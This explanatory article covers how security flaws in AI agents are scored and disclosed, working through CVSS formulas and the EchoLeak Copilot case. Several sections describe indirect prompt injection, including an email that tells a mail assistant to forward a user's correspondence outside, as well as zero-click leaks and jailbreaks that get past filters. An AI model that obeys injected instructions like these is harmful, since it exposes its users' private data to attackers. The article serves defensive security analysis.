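# How security flaws in AI agents are rated for severity and disclosed

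## What a severity rating measures, and what counts as an agent flaw

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions the agent can call to do things like read mail, create a database record or run a command. Like other software, agents have security flaws. A loose system of companies, researchers and public bodies assigns them ID numbers, rates their severity and publishes them. The usual rating is a score from 0 to 10 with a label, the highest of which is "critical". Security teams use the rating to decide what to repair first, companies that reward outsiders for finding flaws use it to decide how much to pay, and journalists put it in headlines.

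A severity rating depends on judgements about what an attacker needs to start, whose authority the agent holds, and what the agent can do with that authority. Most of the people who make these judgements have some stake in the result.

### An assistant with a mailbox

Suppose an employee has an email assistant with one tool that reads her mailbox and another that sends messages. She has connected it to her own account, so the mail server treats the assistant's requests as hers. This is called delegated authority. She asks for a summary of her new mail, and the software puts the text of the messages into the model's input beside her request. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward some of her correspondence to an outside address. The model receives all of this as one run of text, with no reliable marker separating the employee's words from the stranger's. If it follows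 the stranger's instruction, it calls the sending tool, and the server delivers the messages because the request comes from a valid account.

A prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model treats as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, as it does here, so the attacker never needs access to the assistant. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, when the common assumption was still that whoever typed the prompt was the user. They argued that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions", and they demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and test applications of their own.

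How much harm an injection can do depends partly on the assistant's tools. Without the sending tool, the stranger's line could do little more than spoil the summary, unless the assistant had some other way to pass data out. If the assistant could also read the company's shared files, the loss could extend far beyond one mailbox.

In 2025 the research group Aim Labs reported a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office documents and mail, and called it EchoLeak. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, untrusted outside input could make the model leak anything Copilot could access, including chat logs, stored files and Teams messages. The flaw was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to open or press anything.

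### Severity, risk and exploitation

EchoLeak's official name is CVE-2025-32711. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public scheme that gives each disclosed flaw one identifier so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. A CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA, assigns the identifier and writes the record. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), software suppliers, researchers, national response teams and bounty providers can all be CNAs. The CNA whose remit fits best gets the first chance to assign the identifier, and this is often the product's supplier. Microsoft is a CNA and wrote the record for EchoLeak. The US standards agency NIST lists all CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and adds its own analysis to some of them.

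Most published scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which a non-profit body called FIRST maintains. The rater answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a number. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* gives the bands for the current versions:

| Score | Word |
|---|---|
| 0.1–3.9 | Low |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium |
| 7.0–8.9 | High |
| 9.0–10.0 | Critical |

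A score of 0.0 means "None". The bands have fixed cutoffs, so a tenth of a point can separate a "high" flaw from a "critical" one.

The number measures severity, meaning how bad the consequences of an attack would be and how easily an attacker could cause them. Risk combines severity with the likelihood of an attack and the value of what a particular organisation has exposed. If two firms run the mail assistant described above, one on a mailbox that receives newsletters and the other on the mailbox of a lawyer handling a takeover, the flaw is equally severe in both, but the second firm has far more to lose. One of FIRST's main purposes in releasing version 3.1 in 2019 was to stress that nobody should assess risk by the score alone, according to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023).

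People routinely judge a flaw by its published CVSS score alone, partly because that score is usually all they have. CVSS also includes questions about current attacks and about conditions in a particular organisation, but the National Vulnerability Database answers only the base questions, which cover the flaw's innate characteristics, and leaves the rest to each customer. A speaker at the DEF CON security conference, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'*, called it unpopular but true that vulnerabilities do not all matter equally "for you and your organization".

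Exploitation, the third kind of information, is whether anyone has used the flaw in an attack. The EchoLeak record in the public database GCVE (2025) includes all of these kinds. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), and the NVD scored it 7.5 (high). Three days after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) entered "none" under exploitation, which reflects only the evidence at that date. The record also includes a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model that estimates the chance of attacks on a flaw in the next thirty days. In November 2026 the score was 0.0717, or about 7 per cent, which was higher than the scores of roughly 94 per cent of the flaws in the model.

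That last figure was a very poor guide to the danger Copilot customers faced in November 2026, which was close to zero. Copilot is a hosted service, so Microsoft runs it and customers have no copies of their own to repair. According to the security firm Field Effect, Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, and customers did not need to do anything. The firm also reported no evidence of attacks. A flaw can therefore be critical in severity even when it shows no sign of exploitation and poses almost no remaining risk.

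### Who does the rating

Whoever finds a flaw is usually the first to describe it publicly, and is often a security firm that sells protection against that class of flaw. Such a firm can profit from a frightening name and a claim to be first. Aim Labs put EchoLeak in a new class it had devised, "LLM Scope Violation", while Microsoft filed it in the GCVE record under CWE-74, an existing category for injection flaws in general. Firms that only write about other people's findings have similar reasons to sound alarmed. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026), written for IBM, warns at length about agents and closes with a trial offer for IBM's threat-intelligence service. These incentives don't make the findings false. Microsoft had no wish to advertise for Aim Labs but still rated EchoLeak critical.

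Vendors, by contrast, have a reason to rate flaws low, because a high score embarrasses them and may reduce sales. But they also have a reason to rate flaws high, because a high score persuades customers to install an update. In the EchoLeak case, the vendor's score was nearly two points higher than the public database's. One case is little evidence about vendors in general, but it shows that they don't always underrate their own flaws. A vendor that is a CNA also makes the first decision on whether a report describes a vulnerability at all. Under the CVE Program's rules, if it decides that an unpublished report does not, a reporter who disagrees has to go through a dispute procedure.

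The NVD is the nearest thing to a neutral rater because it sells no product and its reputation doesn't depend on any particular flaw. But when a vendor withholds details, the NVD assumes the worst for each missing answer, so a flaw announced with no details gets 10.0. This gives vendors some reason to disclose the details.

NIST (2026) reported that its staff could not keep up with CVE submissions, which rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, even though they analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), since 15 April 2026 NIST has given priority to flaws with known exploitation, flaws in software that the federal government uses and flaws in designated critical software. NIST also no longer routinely adds a second score where a CNA has supplied one, though anybody may ask for it. A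 new flaw like EchoLeak would therefore carry only Microsoft's score of 9.3 by default. Because most flaws in agents are recent, the vendor's score will often be the only one, and the worst-case rule will have much less effect on a vendor that publishes a score but few details.

Bounty platforms run reward programmes on behalf of companies. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) describes how these programmes traditionally pay by severity, with more for a critical finding than for a high one. A higher rating therefore earns the finder more money at the company's expense. The platform has to keep both satisfied, though the company is its customer. Barlow writes for the platform Intigriti, and to address the weaknesses of CVSS she proposes a severity table that Intigriti draws up together with the customer. Such a table may well fit the customer's business better than a general standard does, but it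 also lets the party that pays the rewards help define what counts as severe.

The finder of an agent flaw can thus call it a new class of danger while the vendor scores it 9.3, the NVD scores it 7.5, and a bounty platform assigns it a price from a list. What "critical" means in a headline therefore depends on who gave the rating.

### Three things the press calls "AI-driven"

News reports use "AI-driven" and similar labels for flaws that have little in common. Some are ordinary software bugs in a product that happens to be an agent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, had one such bug, which researchers at Oasis Security named ClawJacked. A malicious website could take over a visitor's copy of OpenClaw by brute force, trying guesses until one worked. Ristig and Hill present this as a case of indirect prompt injection, but by their own description the attacker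 gets in without misleading the model. The agent's powers matter afterwards, because whoever controls it can use its access to files and accounts. The ServiceNow flaw CVE-2025-12420, or "BodySnatcher", was likewise a failure of the identity checks that control access to a company's agents.

Other flaws let an attacker steer the model, as in EchoLeak and the stranger's letter in the mail example. The model acts on text from someone with no right to give it orders, even though the login may work perfectly and the program may contain no bug in the traditional sense. A developer can close a hole in a login check and test that it is closed. It is much harder to stop a model from being swayed by instructions in what it reads, so developers often limit what the agent can reach or send instead.

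Agent flaws, properly speaking, are bugs in agent products and flaws that work by steering a model. They do not include flaws that an AI system finds in somebody else's software. Who or what found a flaw has no bearing on its severity. In September 2026, for example, an attacker's AI agents discovered and exploited an ordinary file-upload flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. Amazon made the case public that November, and both Constantin's *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) report it. Discovery by AI has become common enough that the CVE Program plans a special role for AI companies that report flaws in bulk, described in its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*.

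### Security flaws and bad answers

A chatbot that produces hateful text does not necessarily have a security flaw, and CVSS is useful only for rating security flaws. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (whether data stay correct) or availability (whether the system works). Under its rules, a problem without a security impact should not be recognised as a vulnerability. CVSS scores the same three kinds of damage. If a rater selects "none" for all three, the formula returns 0.0, even for hateful text.

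Barlow gives two clear examples. In one, a prompt injection makes a shop's chatbot call its order-lookup tool without proper authorisation and return another customer's order. This breaches confidentiality, so CVSS applies. In the other, a model writes hateful language on demand. No data leaks and no tool malfunctions, but the harm to the company could be large if the text was meant to promote a children's book, and trivial if it sat on an internal page. She is right that a technical score cannot measure this harm. (CVSS 4.0 has a Safety metric, but it covers physical injury that results from exploiting a technical flaw.) Her other example, of a bank and an entertainment company with the same flaw and the same score, is weaker support for a separate scale, because it shows that severity is not the same as risk, which is true of flaws in any software.

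Some jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its own restrictions, count as vulnerabilities and others don't. The CVE Program advises against counting something as a vulnerability if it merely bypasses a detection or protection technique that is inherently imperfect. A filter for malicious prompts seems to be such a technique. If so, getting a prompt past the filter would not qualify for a CVE identifier by itself, but getting one past the filter and then reading another user's mail would. The program's rules also forbid CNAs from deciding solely on the type of technology, so they can't refuse an identifier just because the flaw involves AI.

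A flaw without a CVE number may still be harmful. Ristig and Hill count more than 255 security advisories for OpenClaw, many of them without a CVE number because disclosures came faster than anyone assigned numbers. Tools that track flaws by CVE number can miss these.

The boundary is harder to draw for agents than Barlow's two examples suggest. She lists "unsafe tool use" among the safety findings that may not map cleanly onto the three kinds of damage, but a tool that sends a file or deletes a record has plainly caused one of them. Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose the stranger's letter makes the mail assistant leave one message out of the morning summary, or report new bank details that a supplier never sent. The mailbox is intact and nothing has leaked. A rater could call that a wrong answer, which scores nothing, or could say that an outsider has altered information the employee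 relies on, which is damage to integrity and gets a score.

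## How the standard score is worked out for an agent flaw

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and the NVD scored it 7.5, both using the formula in CVSS version 3.1, although FIRST had released version 4.0 in November 2023. They agreed on six of the formula's eight questions but differed on whether the damage crossed a security boundary and whether the attacker could alter data as well as read it.

### The formula in version 3.1

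FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines eight base metrics, four of which measure how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. Attack Vector is where the attacker has to be, from anywhere on the internet to within physical reach of the machine. Attack Complexity is whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Privileges Required is the access an attacker must already have, and User Interaction is whether anyone else has to take part.

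Three more metrics rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. For confidentiality, "high" means that the attacker gets everything the affected component holds, or gets only part of it but with direct and serious consequences. Each answer has a fixed number:

| Metric | Values |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
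| Attack Complexity | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | None 0.85, Low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes), High 0.27 (0.5 if scope changes) |
| User Interaction | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The eighth metric, Scope, determines which version of the formula applies. FIRST defines it in terms of a security authority, which is any mechanism that controls who may use which resources, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox. Scope is changed if a flaw in a component under one authority does damage under another; otherwise it is unchanged.

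The calculation then runs as follows, with C, I and A standing for the three damage values:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction
- Impact sub-score (ISS) = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact, scope unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
- Impact, scope changed = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵
- Base score, scope unchanged = Impact + Exploitability
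- Base score, scope changed = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

The score is capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth. If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* has the same formulas.

A second kind of damage adds less to the ISS than it would on its own, because the formula multiplies together what each kind leaves intact. A high confidentiality loss alone gives an ISS of 0.56, while high losses of all three kinds give only 0.915.

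FIRST's working group chose the formula's constants to match its own severity ratings, not to measure anything in the world. It sorted real vulnerabilities into low, medium, high and critical, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to tune the constants until the formula roughly reproduced that sorting. The group accepted errors of up to half a point. In FIRST's own example, a combination meant to be "high" may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

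### EchoLeak scored twice

Raters publish their answers as a vector, a string of abbreviations from which anyone can recalculate the score. In Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the CVE record, Microsoft's base vector starts with AV:N, for an attack over a network. The rest stands for low complexity, no privileges, no user interaction, changed scope, a high loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity and no loss of availability. Microsoft supplied this vector on 11 June 2025, according to the history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The NVD added its own vector on 10 July, with unchanged scope and no loss of integrity, according to CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

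All four exploitability metrics are at their worst values in both vectors, so that part of the sum is the same:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

For Microsoft's vector, the ISS is 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.657. The scope-changed formula turns this into an impact score of 4.717. Adding the exploitability score of 3.887 and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3.

For the NVD's vector, the ISS is 0.56, and the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Adding 3.887 gives 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists the NVD's sub-scores as 3.6 and 3.9, which match these figures to one decimal place.

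Changing one answer at a time separates the two disagreements:

| | Integrity loss none | Integrity loss low |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Scope changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Microsoft's scope rating adds 1.1 points to EchoLeak's score, and its integrity rating adds 0.7. The flaw is critical only with both increases, so if Microsoft had agreed with the NVD on either rating, both would have scored EchoLeak as "high".

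The integrity answer is harder to justify from the public record. Microsoft's description mentions only that an attacker could "disclose information over a network". Microsoft may have chosen "low" because the attacker's text also influenced what Copilot did, which is a limited kind of tampering. The NVD's answer fits the description better. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for version 3.1 gives the same vector that the NVD gave EchoLeak to a flaw in which a web server sends the administrator's password to any stranger who makes a simple request.

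FIRST wants raters to score only the impact they know about, as the password example shows. An attacker with an administrator's password could probably do much more, but the rater knows only that the password leaks, so only confidentiality counts. By the same rule, a rater shouldn't score an agent flaw higher just because the leaked mail might help a later attack.

### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) has eleven base metrics. Attack Vector and Privileges Required are much the same as in the previous version, while User Interaction now has three values instead of two. Attack Complexity now covers only the work of getting past security measures. Other conditions that must hold, such as winning a race between two processes, have moved to a new metric called Attack Requirements.

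The remaining six metrics replace Scope. A rater judges confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and again for any subsequent system, meaning any other system the flaw affects. Under 3.1, a rater who found damage to both recorded only the worse. According to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming*, users had found Scope confusing and hard to measure.

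Version 4.0 also drops the single formula. With threat and environmental metrics included, there are about 15 million possible vectors. FIRST sorted them into 270 groups of roughly similar severity and asked experts to compare the groups. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that FIRST ranked the groups using Elo, the system that ranks chess players from the results of their games. Each comparison counts as a match, and the group that the expert considers more severe wins.

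FIRST then asked its working group of more than thirty people to mark where each severity band, such as "critical", begins in the ranking, and five of them did. FIRST averaged their answers and spread the groups in each band across that band's range of scores, so "critical" still runs from 9.0 to 10.0.

To score a flaw, a calculator first finds its group, which FIRST calls a MacroVector. It does this by assigning levels to six sets of related metrics, with level 0 the most severe. One set, for example, combines Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction. A published table gives the score of the most severe vector in each group. Any other vector in the group gets a little less, which the calculator works out by interpolation:

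1. For each set of metrics, it finds how far the table score would fall if that set dropped to the next level.
2. It counts the single-step changes between the flaw's vector and the most severe vector in the group, and divides by the largest number of steps possible in the group.
3. It multiplies the fall in score by that fraction.
4. It averages the results over the sets that have a lower level, subtracts the average from the group's score and rounds to one decimal place.

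An answer can therefore change the score a lot or very little, depending on whether it moves the flaw to another group. For an attack over the network that needs no privileges, changing User Interaction from "none" to "passive" moves the first set from level 0 to level 1, which puts the flaw in a different group. Changing it again from "passive" to "active" leaves the flaw in that group, so only the interpolation lowers the score.

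FIRST reuses the leaked-password example in the 4.0 guide and scores it 8.8, up from 7.5. The comparison is unreliable, though, because the vector printed beside the new score records a loss of availability, while the text describes a loss of confidentiality.

### The metrics that published scores leave out

Both versions have further metrics for adjusting the base score. In 3.1, the temporal metrics cover how mature the available attack code is, whether a fix exists and how confident the rater is in the report. Each one multiplies the base score by a number no greater than 1, so none can raise it. For EchoLeak, Microsoft recorded no known attack code (0.91), an official fix (0.95) and a confirmed report (1). Multiplying the base score of 9.3 by these numbers and rounding up gives 8.1, which is "high", but the base score was still the one widely quoted.

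In 4.0, a single threat metric called Exploit Maturity replaces all three. If nobody fills it in, the score is calculated as if attacks were already happening. FIRST introduced the change partly because of complaints that base scores were too high. A user who finds no sign of attacks or attack code can use the metric to lower the score.

Environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the score to its own circumstances. It can override any base answer that doesn't hold on its systems, and state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter to it. The score can change a lot, as it does when the NVD's vector for EchoLeak is applied to the two firms compared earlier, the one that receives newsletters and the takeover lawyer's. In CVSS 3.1, a low confidentiality requirement halves the confidentiality value of 0.56, and the newsletter firm's score falls from 7.5 to 5.7. A high requirement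 multiplies that value by 1.5, and the law firm's score rises to 9.3. This matches Microsoft's score only by coincidence, but a law firm could have started from the NVD's "high" rating and reached "critical" by following the standard.

Version 4.0 treats an unstated requirement as high, where 3.1 treats it as medium. The 4.0 base score therefore already assumes an organisation with a great deal to lose, so stating a requirement can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

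Version 4.0 added supplemental metrics, which do not affect the score. They cover physical safety, whether an attacker could automate the attack across many targets, how the system recovers, how much an attacker gains from a single success, how much effort a response takes, and how urgent the supplier considers the flaw. FIRST took the automation question from SSVC, a separate decision method that CISA uses. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces CISA's SSVC decision for EchoLeak, in which CISA answered "yes" to the automation question.

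Suppliers and databases usually publish only base scores because a base score is meant to apply everywhere and stay the same over time. A supplier can't know what its customers keep in their mailboxes, and evidence about attacks can change within a day. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that customers add the other metrics themselves. FIRST also wants every published score to be labelled with the metrics used: CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BT with threat metrics, CVSS-BE with environmental metrics and CVSS-BTE with both. An unlabelled "9.3" in a headline is almost always a CVSS-B score.

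### Questions that fit agents badly

FIRST's 4.0 guide has no advice on AI. OWASP, a non-profit software-security group, calls CVSS insufficient for AI systems on the page for its own *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*. Raters who stay with CVSS have to reason from examples about browsers, databases and document readers. Much depends on how they do it, as EchoLeak's two vectors show when a single exploitability answer changes:

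| Change to the vector | Microsoft's 9.3 becomes | The NVD's 7.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| User Interaction: required | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Attack Complexity: high | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Privileges Required: low | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Attack Vector: local | 7.9 | 6.2 |

Any one of these changes would turn Microsoft's "critical" into "high" and the NVD's "high" into "medium".

According to Field Effect, flaws like EchoLeak leak data "without user intent or interaction". A social-media post that Intruder reproduces gives a slightly different account, in which the message sits unread until someone asks the assistant a routine question and the assistant pulls it in. If that is right, the victim doesn't have to click on anything but does have to ask the assistant a question.

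Under CVSS 3.1, User Interaction is "required" if a user must take some action before the attack can work. FIRST explains the metric as a test of whether the attacker can succeed at will, and an attacker who has to wait for a user to ask Copilot a question can't. A literal reading therefore favours "required", although both Microsoft and the NVD chose "none". The argument for their choice is that people ask Copilot questions all day, so the attacker barely has to wait. That is a good point about how likely the user's action is, but the metric doesn't measure likelihood.

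Version 4.0 has a better option, "passive", which covers involuntary steps such as opening a web page that an attacker has altered. An employee who asks an agent to summarise her mail is in much the same position. The value "none" is right for an agent that processes messages as they arrive with nobody present. An agent reading a message doesn't count as user interaction, because FIRST defines a user as an authorised human being.

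Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an injection may succeed in one run and fail in the next. Under CVSS 3.1, attack complexity is "low" if the attacker can expect repeatable success and "high" if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. FIRST lists race conditions under "high". An injection that works one time in ten seems similar in this respect, so on a plain reading its complexity is also "high".

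That lowers the score considerably for what may be a small obstacle, since sending more messages takes little effort. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who sends twenty messages has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. The attempts may not be independent, though, because a filter that stops one message may stop all twenty.

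FIRST says that Attack Complexity in CVSS 4.0 does not depend on the number of attempts. It is "high" if the attacker has to get around a defence, which would include a filter built to catch injections. An attack's unreliability alone belongs under Attack Requirements, if anywhere. FIRST sets that metric to "none" for attacks that work in all or most instances, but does not define "most" as a percentage. An injection that works nine times in ten would seem to qualify for "none", but not one that works one time in ten.

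Either heading gives the same score, because high complexity without special requirements and low complexity with them are both at the top of the same level. The score does depend on whether the rater penalises unreliability at all. For a hosted agent, the right rating may also change after publication, since the vendor can replace the model and so change the attack's success rate, even though base metrics are supposed to stay constant.

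Privileges Required covers only the privileges the attacker has before the attack. If a stranger can carry out the attack by sending an email, it is rated "none", however much the agent can do. It would be "low" if the attacker first needed an ordinary account inside the company, for instance to plant malicious text in a shared document.

The damage metrics account for the agent's own authority. FIRST tells raters to count only what the attacker gains, so when a stranger gains the use of an agent's access, all of that access counts. But the top rating on these metrics is "high". An agent that exposes one employee's entire mailbox can already be rated "high" for confidentiality, and one that exposes every mailbox in the company can't be rated higher. Version 4.0 draws this distinction in a supplemental metric, Value Density, which doesn't affect the score. FIRST illustrates it by contrasting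 an attack on a single email client with one on a central mail server. The coarse rating scale may be part of the reason that Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, found little variation when they applied CVSS and similar systems to 56 attacks on language models.

Attack Vector records where an attack comes from, and FIRST's guidance supports two answers for an injection sent by email. If one program receives malicious data over a network and passes it to a separate program that has the flaw, FIRST scores the attack as "local". Its example is a browser that downloads a document for a word processor to open, and a mail server that passes messages to an assistant is fairly similar. However, FIRST also tells raters to choose "network" when the attack needs a network connection to succeed, as when an attacker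 tricks a local program into sending sensitive data to an outside server. Both raters chose "network" for EchoLeak, which is the better answer because the attack sent data out and Copilot is itself an online service.

### Where the agent ends and the mailbox begins

The choice of Scope changed EchoLeak's score the most, and it depends on where a rater draws the boundary of the system. Deciding where the model belongs is the easier part. CVSS 4.0 defines a system as something that serves a purpose from the customer's point of view, including any part that works only for that system. Customers buy Copilot as a single product, so its model and the software around it belong to the same system. A model that serves many products is harder to place, but nobody's score for EchoLeak depends on that.

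The mailbox is harder to classify. Both versions count a database that serves only one application as part of that application. But a company's mail store serves phones, desktop programs and search tools as well as the assistant, and it has its own access rules. This favours treating it as a separate system, which would make scope "changed" in 3.1.

Two of FIRST's other examples favour "unchanged". The first is SQL injection, an attack that sends unauthorised commands to a website's database. FIRST doesn't usually treat this as a change of scope, because it assumes the website and the database share credentials. An assistant that signs in to the mail server as the employee similarly uses the employee's credentials. The second is an application that already gives users restricted access to resources it shares with other programs. If an attacker exploits it to reach more of those resources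 than he should, FIRST sees no damage to a subsequent system, because a valid path across the boundary already existed. Copilot's access to mail is also a valid path that existed before the attack.

The disagreement is about what counts as violating a system's security policy. When an assistant following injected instructions fetches a message, the mail server checks the account, finds it valid and returns the message, as designed. If that check is the whole policy, nothing outside the assistant has failed. But if the policy is that strangers may not read the company's mail, the attack has violated it, whatever account made the request. FIRST defines a security policy as the rules for how a system or organisation protects its sensitive resources, which allows both readings. The broader reading seems closer to what a customer would mean by a breach, and on that reading Microsoft's answer on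 Scope is sound even if its answer on integrity is doubtful.

Other Copilot flaws have been scored with scope "unchanged". STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) gives that value for CVE-2025-53787, a later information leak in Copilot's chat feature, and STAR Labs also lists it for CVE-2025-53774 in the same feature. The flaws may differ in ways that justify this, but leaks from Copilot are clearly not always scored as "changed". Developers of ordinary software also have trouble deciding on scope. In the forum thread *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a contributor to the wiki program XWiki described using a personal rule, "changed" for anything that reached data outside XWiki on the server, and noted that the project's security policy gave no guidance on this.

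The boundary still matters in version 4.0, but it is less of an all-or-nothing choice. If a rater counts the mailbox as part of Copilot, the serious loss of confidentiality falls on the vulnerable system. That puts EchoLeak at level 1 for damage to the vulnerable system and level 2, the least severe, for damage to subsequent systems. If the mailbox is separate and nothing of Copilot's own leaks, the levels swap. But EchoLeak could expose Copilot's chat histories as well as files stored elsewhere, so a rater could rate the loss as high for both the vulnerable and subsequent systems. EchoLeak would then be at level 1 for both, which is a more severe group than either other reading gives. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still listed the flaw's 4.0 severity as "Pending analysis" in August 2025.

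## How access, privilege and power to act combine

CVSS rates the attacker's access and the resulting damage separately. Researchers who study agents mostly consider how several factors combine: who can get text to the agent, whose authority it holds, what its tools can change or send, and whether a person must approve an action first. Low risk on one factor can make the others matter much less. For example, a stranger who can't get a message to an agent can't use it to delete a company's records, even if the agent has that power. Being able to message an agent is also of little use to an attacker if its only tool looks up the weather.

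The mail assistant described earlier does badly on all four questions. Anyone can send it a message, it acts as the employee, and it can send her correspondence anywhere without asking for confirmation. If she had to confirm each outgoing message, the attack would succeed only if she overlooked an unfamiliar recipient. If the assistant could open only today's mail, the same injection would expose a day of correspondence instead of years.

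OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do, so security teams also have to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

### The confused deputy

That problem is much older than language models. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* recounts a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's Fortran compiler recorded usage statistics in the system directory where it was kept, so it had permission to write to any file there. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. According to the summary in Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy*, one user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote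 the billing records.

Teaching slides from Aarhus University (2023) quote Hardy's diagnosis that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources". These were the user and the compiler's own permission to write in the system directory. When the compiler tried to open the billing file, the operating system could not determine which authority the compiler was using.

The slides also explain why the obvious repairs fall short. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users sometimes have good reason to want files written elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but that directory may not have existed when the programmers wrote the compiler. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files may be just as sensitive.

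Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference to a file that also carries the permission to use it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't pass one for the billing file because he wouldn't have one. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents too.

The mail assistant is a confused deputy when it uses the employee's authority to carry out the stranger's request. It is harder to fix than the compiler, which receives the file name separately and can track where it came from. The assistant's model receives the employee's instructions and the stranger's text together, so the software around it has to enforce any limits.

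Hardy's idea of the confused deputy explains how someone with no rights can cause damage through a program that has them. It doesn't measure how serious the damage is, because it applies equally to a program misused to overwrite a scratch file and one misused to overwrite the payroll.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described three features that are dangerous in combination. They are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into finding private data and sending it to them.

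A single product can supply the whole trifecta. Willison's example is GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents. The server let an agent read private code repositories and public issue reports, which an attacker could write. It also let the agent create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material. Users can also assemble the trifecta themselves by connecting tools from several suppliers, in which case no single supplier can fix it.

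Almost any outside connection can leak data. Willison notes that a tool can do this by loading an image from an attacker's server or by offering the user a link to click. He says vendors promptly fixed nearly all the cases he had collected, usually by blocking the channel that could leak the data.

The trifecta is a good test for the risk of an attacker stealing data, as in EchoLeak, but a poor one for the risk of an attacker destroying it. Suppose an agent reads complaints from the public and can delete customer records, but has no way to send anything out. An attacker couldn't steal the records but might be able to delete them. Willison's sample attack asks an assistant to forward password-reset emails and then delete them from the inbox, and the trifecta accounts only for the forwarding. He presents it as a warning about data theft, so in CVSS terms it covers confidentiality but not integrity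 or availability.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's post and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser, covers more kinds of damage. Meta recommends that, until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
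- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers deleting a record, making a payment and sending data out. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not act autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions.

Meta applies the rule to a mail assistant much like the one above. The developer can remove A by restricting the assistant to messages from trusted senders. Keeping it away from real mailboxes and other sensitive data removes B but makes it nearly useless. The developer can also remove C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent may also change which of these properties it has during a session. For instance, it could do research on the internet, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal files.

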